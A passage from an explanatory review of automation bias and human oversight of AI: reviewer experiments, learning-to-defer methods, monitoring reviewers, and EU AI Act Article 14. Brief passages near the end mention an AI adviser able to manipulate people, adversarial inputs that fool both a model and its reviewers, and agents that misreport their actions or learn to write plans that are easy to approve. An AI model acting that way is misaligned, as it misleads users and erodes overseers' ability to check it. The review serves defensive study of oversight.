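In the experiment, the AI's reliability fell quickly and in the same order for everyone, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't tell whether this mismatch or the AI's errors produced the odd result in that block. The participants also had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, either of which might have helped them resist bad advice.

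How easily people could check the answer may explain the difference from the meal experiment. Someone who doubts a claim about a plate of food can look at the plate again, but a faint heart murmur may be no clearer the second time. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, the participants' behavior looks like the strong form of automation bias, since they had already listened to the evidence and still deferred to the AI.

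### The work of making a correction

Reviewers often have to do more work to disagree with an AI than to accept its answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people. Participants saw tables from company reports and judged whether greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, were correct. Half also had to correct any figure they marked as wrong.

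The extra work of supplying a figure made participants less willing to disagree with the AI. They accepted more of its wrong suggestions, which is the result the paper emphasises, but they also rejected fewer of its correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants who didn't have to supply a figure, and a regression that adjusted for other differences found no effect on accuracy.

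Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm wastes a minute, a design that discourages corrections is bad even if accuracy stays the same. Such a design could also do lasting damage when the reviewers' answers become training data, because the AI is then trained on its own mistakes, which reviewers have approved as correct.

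Some errors were hard to spot. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could recognize as wrong only by understanding the reporting rules. Neither a small bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions, which were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, had any effect.

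### Explanations and displays

Explanations are supposed to let people see where the AI's reasoning has gone wrong. This only works if people check the explanation against the case, but they may instead take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and can strengthen it. In one study they reviewed, heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Other studies found problems with both very complex and very simple explanations.

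The explanation may also be unreliable. Sánchez points out that many explanation methods approximate the model's reasoning after it makes a prediction, and that two methods can explain the same output in contradictory ways. A doctor could check such an explanation carefully and still learn little about how the system reached its answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looking at whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. When participants received explanations but no such feedback, human-AI pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. When they received both, pairs did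 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes zero.

People presumably need to know when the AI was wrong before they can learn which explanations to distrust. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study in the set directly compared people with and without feedback. Timely feedback is also hard to provide in many of the settings where people would most need it. For example, a commander may never learn whether the system identified a target correctly.

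The National Academies report uses a 1994 study by Endsley and Kiris to show how the form of advice matters. They compared ways of showing an AI's confidence, including percentages, bars, rankings and categories such as high, medium and low. The advice did not significantly improve performance, even for novices, and most formats slowed people down. People were slightly faster with categories than with no confidence information.

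Friesen and colleagues (2021) changed the advice that a helicopter planning system gave pilots. When the system showed a single flight path, pilots tended to follow it even if another would have saved time and fuel. They were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed several possible paths and the constraints on the flight. This fits the earlier flight-planning experiment, in which pilots treated the computer's one suggestion as the default. Showing several options makes the user choose, but it can't help if the system leaves out the best option or gets the constraints wrong.

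### Training, selection and accountability

Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The benefit of training people in AI is less clear. In another trial in the same review, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model that were either sound or contained deliberate errors. Those given errors reasoned less accurately. The course evidently did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped. More specific preparation has worked better in some experiments. Skitka's students made fewer commission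 errors after learning about them, and Wilson and colleagues' participants made less stereotyped choices after taking an implicit association test, though the latter result is tentative.

An organisation could also choose its reviewers by their attitudes. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Four of the seven suggestions used to measure accuracy were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, scepticism could easily make a reviewer less accurate.

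Skitka's students made more errors if they felt that the monitor let them off-load responsibility, so making people feel responsible might help, but the little direct evidence is not encouraging. In an experiment on choosing job candidates that Romeo and Conti review, emphasising participants' responsibility did not significantly increase how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations. Telling them that the AI could make errors did, and those who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. People may need to know what to look for more than they need a reminder that the decision is theirs.

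### The cost of rejecting good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were of similar age to the cadets and had also attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

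In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, AI knowledge and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. But algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

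The aversion figures may be unreliable. According to the paper, they cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count of rejected advice therefore probably includes rounds in which a cadet was already right, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If so, 44% greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice, and the similarity between the groups is weak evidence about aversion.

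The comparison can't show that military education made the difference either. Cadets were already better at the task during practice, answering 77% correctly compared with the public's 52%, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. Cadets also changed their answers less often, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. People who rarely change their answers are rarely misled by bad advice, but they also miss chances to correct their mistakes.

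Reducing automation bias may not reduce algorithm aversion, and may increase it, because a measure can make people less willing to accept any advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Only a measure that improves this judgment reduces both errors. Cognitive forcing in the meal experiment seems to have made people more willing to disagree with the AI, while the extra work in the emissions experiment made them less willing. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either experiment.

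When an AI is usually right, a small rise in how often people reject its correct answers can cancel a large improvement in how often they catch its errors. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of cases and a new procedure cuts the share of its errors that people miss from 60% to 40%. That removes 2 errors per 100 cases. If people also start rejecting an extra 2.2% of the AI's correct answers, they add about 2 errors per 100 cases (0.90 × 2.2%). Testing reviewers only on wrong advice would show a one-third reduction in missed errors but none of the new errors.

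## Changing the AI system and monitoring the pair

The measures described so far are meant to improve the review without changing the AI system. Developers can also remove some of the system's errors before the review, or change which cases the system decides.

### Audits before deployment

A label audit is a check for wrong answers in the data a system learns from. The 3.4% average error rate that the National Academies cited comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The researchers used trained models to flag suspicious labels, then had people check them. Only about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the human check was essential. The figure is five years old and describes public benchmarks, so an organisation still has to audit its own data.

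This method finds scattered mistakes better than shared ones. If all the annotators undervalue the same kind of job candidate, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, so it won't flag those labels as suspicious. To find a shared bias, an auditor needs evidence that the annotators did not produce, such as a biopsy result. Sometimes no such evidence exists. As Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a company that declines a purchase as fraudulent never finds out whether it was.

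Clean data can still leave out people or situations the system will be used for, so auditors also compare error rates between subgroups. If a group makes up 10% of cases, an AI system could be wrong on 20% of that group and 3.3% of the other cases, and its overall error rate would be only 5%. Error rates are hard to estimate for small groups, however. If the system makes five errors in 50 cases, its observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

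Auditors should also ask which cases the developers excluded. The Google system in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* excluded mammograms with missing views and cases with breast implants, so its measured accuracy doesn't cover them.

### Testing the model with its users

Model audits measure the AI's error rate, *e*, but not what share of its errors people miss (*m*) or what share of its correct answers they reject (*r*). Suppose one model errs on 8% of cases and people miss 70% of its errors, while another errs on 10% but its errors are more obvious, so people miss 30% of them. If people reject no correct answers, the first pair errs on 5.6% of cases and the second on 3%. A developer who tested the models without people would pick the first model, even though the second makes the better team. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025)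 cites earlier research that found the most accurate algorithm does not always make the best team.

With a language model, the number of errors people miss may also depend on how the model writes. Cheng, Chan and colleagues studied this in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026). By rhetorical misalignment they mean that a model's wording leads someone to a worse decision than a rational use of the same information would. They measure the loss as

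loss = *R*\* − *R*

where *R*\* is the expected payoff for a perfectly rational reader of the AI's message and *R* is the expected payoff for the actual reader. The gap includes mistakes that the reader would have made with any wording, so its size alone doesn't show what the wording did.

In their human study, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered US medical licensing questions, read an AI analysis and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. But on average across eight models, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no problem, then switched after the AI raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss.

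These changes can't all be attributed to wording, because no group read the same facts in neutral language and because people abandoned correct answers more often when the AI's answer was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%).

A second test tried to hold the facts constant by having each model write up the same set of neutral claims. Another language model then played two readers, one instructed to reason rationally and the other to show human biases. With text from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the rational reader got 80.1% of questions right and the biased reader got 74.0%. With text from GPT-5.1, the figures were 92.3% and 91.9%, and there was also little or no gap with text from the other larger models.

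The rational reader's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%, depending on which model wrote the text. It would have been about the same for every model if only the wording had differed, so the weaker models probably lost or garbled some of the facts. Developers could use a test like this to find suspicious wording cheaply, but they would need real users to confirm that it does harm.

### Learning to defer

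Developers can also train an AI system to decide which cases to answer and which to leave to a person, so that people no longer see every case. This approach is called learning to defer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) developed it from an older method in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. The older method applies the same penalty to every case the model passes on, as if the person were equally good at all of them. But if a model has low confidence about an unusual kind of skin cancer that the doctor is even worse at recognising, the model should still answer.

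The objective is to minimise the expected loss of the AI on the cases it keeps plus that of the person on the cases it passes on:

*L* = E[(1 − *s*(*x*)) × *ℓ*(*a*(*x*), *y*) + *s*(*x*) × *ℓ*(*p*, *y*)]

Here *x* is the AI's input for a case, *y* is the correct answer, *a*(*x*) is the AI's answer and *p* is the person's. The switch *s*(*x*) is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if the AI answers it. In the simplest version, the loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best rule is then to pass a case to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the AI's best possible answer.

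Take two equally common types of case, with these invented error rates:

| Who decides | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Person | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |
| AI for type A, person for type B | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

Although the person is better overall, the AI is better on type A. Sending each type of case to whichever of them handles it better cuts errors by 40% compared with the person alone, even though neither has improved.

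A computer can't easily minimise this loss directly, because small changes to a model usually leave the number of errors unchanged and so give no hint of which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training example, the system minimises

−log *q*(*y*) − [*p* = *y*] × log *q*(defer)

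where *q* is the probability that the system gives to each option, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Training always rewards the correct answer, but rewards deferring only on examples that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution to this easier problem follows the best routing rule.

They also recommend training the AI's answers and its routing together, so that a limited model can concentrate on the cases where the person is weak. Leitão and colleagues object that such a model learns little about the cases it passes on, so it can't give useful advice on them or take over if the staff are away.

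Madras and colleagues tested their method on records of criminal defendants and patients, with simulated decision-makers. In one test, they made the simulated person unreliable for some groups by reversing 30% of the decisions about those groups. The system learned to send the person fewer cases from those groups. When the simulated person was heavily biased, the system sent cases from the two groups at different rates to counteract the bias. This is promising, but the researchers had correct answers that revealed the simulated person's errors.

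### When the person's errors are hidden or change

Suppose the labels in the example above are the person's own past decisions. The person now appears to make no errors, so the system passes everything on. The true error rate goes back to 12.5%, while the system's records show 0%. The same thing can happen when colleagues who share the person's biases provide the labels.

Newer methods can also have this weakness. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes rules for when to release an AI's answers and when to send them to experts, while controlling the error rate among the released answers. The experts judge those answers by the standards they apply to their own work. This is sensible if no better standard exists, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the experts make.

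People's accuracy also changes. If the person in the example gets tired and errs on 35% of type B cases, the routed pair errs on 20% of cases overall, more than the AI would alone. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

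Their own system learns how a person's accuracy tends to change over a session and updates its estimate using feedback on whether recent decisions were right. They tested it by replaying, in the original order, image labels that three real annotators had given earlier, so nobody worked with the system live. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be chance. Once the system stops passing cases to someone, it can't detect that their accuracy has recovered. Sending that person an occasional case would help.

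The routing can also change how accurately the person judges cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that deferral systems pass a disproportionate number of rare cases to people. With chest X-rays, systems that passed on about 10% of all cases passed on 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. The researchers then had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Those who saw an even mix got 72% of the smooth galaxies right, compared with 62% when 90% of the images were smooth.

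The participants didn't know what mix to expect. They seem to have become suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row and then switched to a wrong answer, although the evidence for this is exploratory. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either skewed one. A designer who tested people on an even mix would therefore overestimate their accuracy on the cases the system actually sends them. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

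*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that a simpler rule worked well with real users in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way rather than from showing people the prediction. People made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is another reason not to have them review those cases. But under this policy, nobody can catch the AI's mistakes when it is confident.

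### Predicting a person's biases

Learning to defer needs only an estimate of how often a person is right. The models called for in objective 8-4 would have to predict the biases themselves. One candidate is instance-based learning, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere set out in *Instance-Based Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2003). It treats decisions as the product of remembered experiences and works in five steps:

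1. The model stores each experience as an instance, made up of a situation, a choice and its outcome.
2. In a new situation, it gives each stored instance an activation, which is higher for instances that are recent, frequent or similar to the present.
3. It converts the activations into probabilities of recall and uses them to calculate the expected value of each choice.
4. It picks the choice with the highest value.
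5. It stores the result, which affects the next decision.

To get the value in step 3, the model multiplies each remembered outcome by its probability of recall and adds the results. If someone remembers a recent gain of 50 points with probability 0.8 and an older loss of 100 with probability 0.2, the choice has a value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. The model predicts that they will try it again, although they have lost points overall. This bias towards recent events comes from the way memory works in the model, not from a rule programmed into step 4.

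Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) applied this to cyber defence in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*. In their game, people played insiders attacking computers that might be monitored. After choosing a target, they saw a possibly false message about whether it was being monitored, then attacked or withdrew. They attacked far more often than perfectly rational players would, and the instance-based model predicted this accurately. The researchers proposed giving the model each player's actual history, so that it could predict their next move and a defender could choose the message most likely to deter them.

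Predicting people's choices in a game is still far from reducing bias in a human-AI team. An AI adviser could use such a model to detect that a doctor has begun to accept all its advice, and then ask for the doctor's own answer first. But the model would predict only the doctor's tendency, not whether the advice was right. An adviser that pushed harder when it was confident would do the most damage when it was confident and wrong. A system that can predict which message will change someone's mind can also manipulate them.

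### Attackers

Attackers can exploit the AI's weaknesses and the reviewer's at the same time. The National Academies noted that small changes to an image can fool a machine-learning system even though people easily recognise what it shows. A person who sees the original image is therefore a valuable check. But if staff look only at cases the AI has flagged, an attacker who fools the AI also gets past the staff. Defenders can reduce this risk by having staff inspect a random sample of unflagged cases and by testing the AI and its reviewers together under simulated attack.

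Attackers have biases too, and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up a programme called ReSCIND to find ways to use them for defence. The false messages in Cranford's game illustrate the idea, but players in a points game risk much less than real intruders and may behave differently.

### Reviewing agents

All of this is harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use tools such as browsers and file systems. Someone reviewing a diagnosis has one answer to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain that an agent's user may have to follow a plan, a stream of actions and the reasons for each, all appearing faster than anyone can read. A user who checks only the final result may be too late, because the agent could already have deleted files or transferred money. The agent's own account of what it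 did may also be wrong.

Agents often ask permission before acting, but people who get many requests stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and often work. Training the agent on users' approvals may teach it to write plans that are easy to approve.

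Asking users to think carefully before every step would probably make the fatigue worse. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without permission, letting it finish a unit of work before review, and having software check whatever doesn't require judgement. They do not test these proposals. There is still little evidence from real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), itself an exploratory study of software developers, describes most earlier research as either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks.

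### Monitoring in use

Once a system is in use, an organisation can estimate *m* directly by planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the reviewers miss. If they miss 12 of 40, the estimate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 18% to 45%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The organisation must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

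The planted errors should be about as hard to catch as real ones. Reviewers in the emissions experiment usually caught mistyped digits, so a test made up of those would greatly overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Planted errors should also be rare. Pesenti and colleagues cite research in which people searching images missed targets more often when they were rare, so reviewers may do better in a test full of errors than in their normal work.

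A test like this doesn't measure *r*, so the organisation also has to check a sample of cases where reviewers overruled the AI. Otherwise it might reward reviewers for rejecting everything. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use such records for surveillance, and that people will work towards whatever the test measures.

Some failures are visible only across many cases. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants mostly failed to notice that an AI's performance had collapsed. They want hospitals and developers to share accountability with doctors. Hospitals and developers can track changes in how common a disease appears to be, or in the mix of patients.

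Germany's breast-screening programme shows that large-scale monitoring is feasible. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The AI offered predictions only when it was confident. The vendor monitored these predictions live, and the researchers reported results by age, breast density and type of cancer. They also allowed updates to the AI during the study, as happens in practice. Each update can change *e*, *m* and *r*, so an organisation can't rely on test results from before it.

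The EU AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Deployers must assign competent people to this work and monitor the system in use. The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

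Awareness is a weak safeguard. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, telling people that they must verify the computer's instructions did not reduce their errors. Article 14 sets no limit on the share of an AI's errors that reviewers may miss, so a deployer could have trained, well-informed reviewers and still not know whether they catch any of them.
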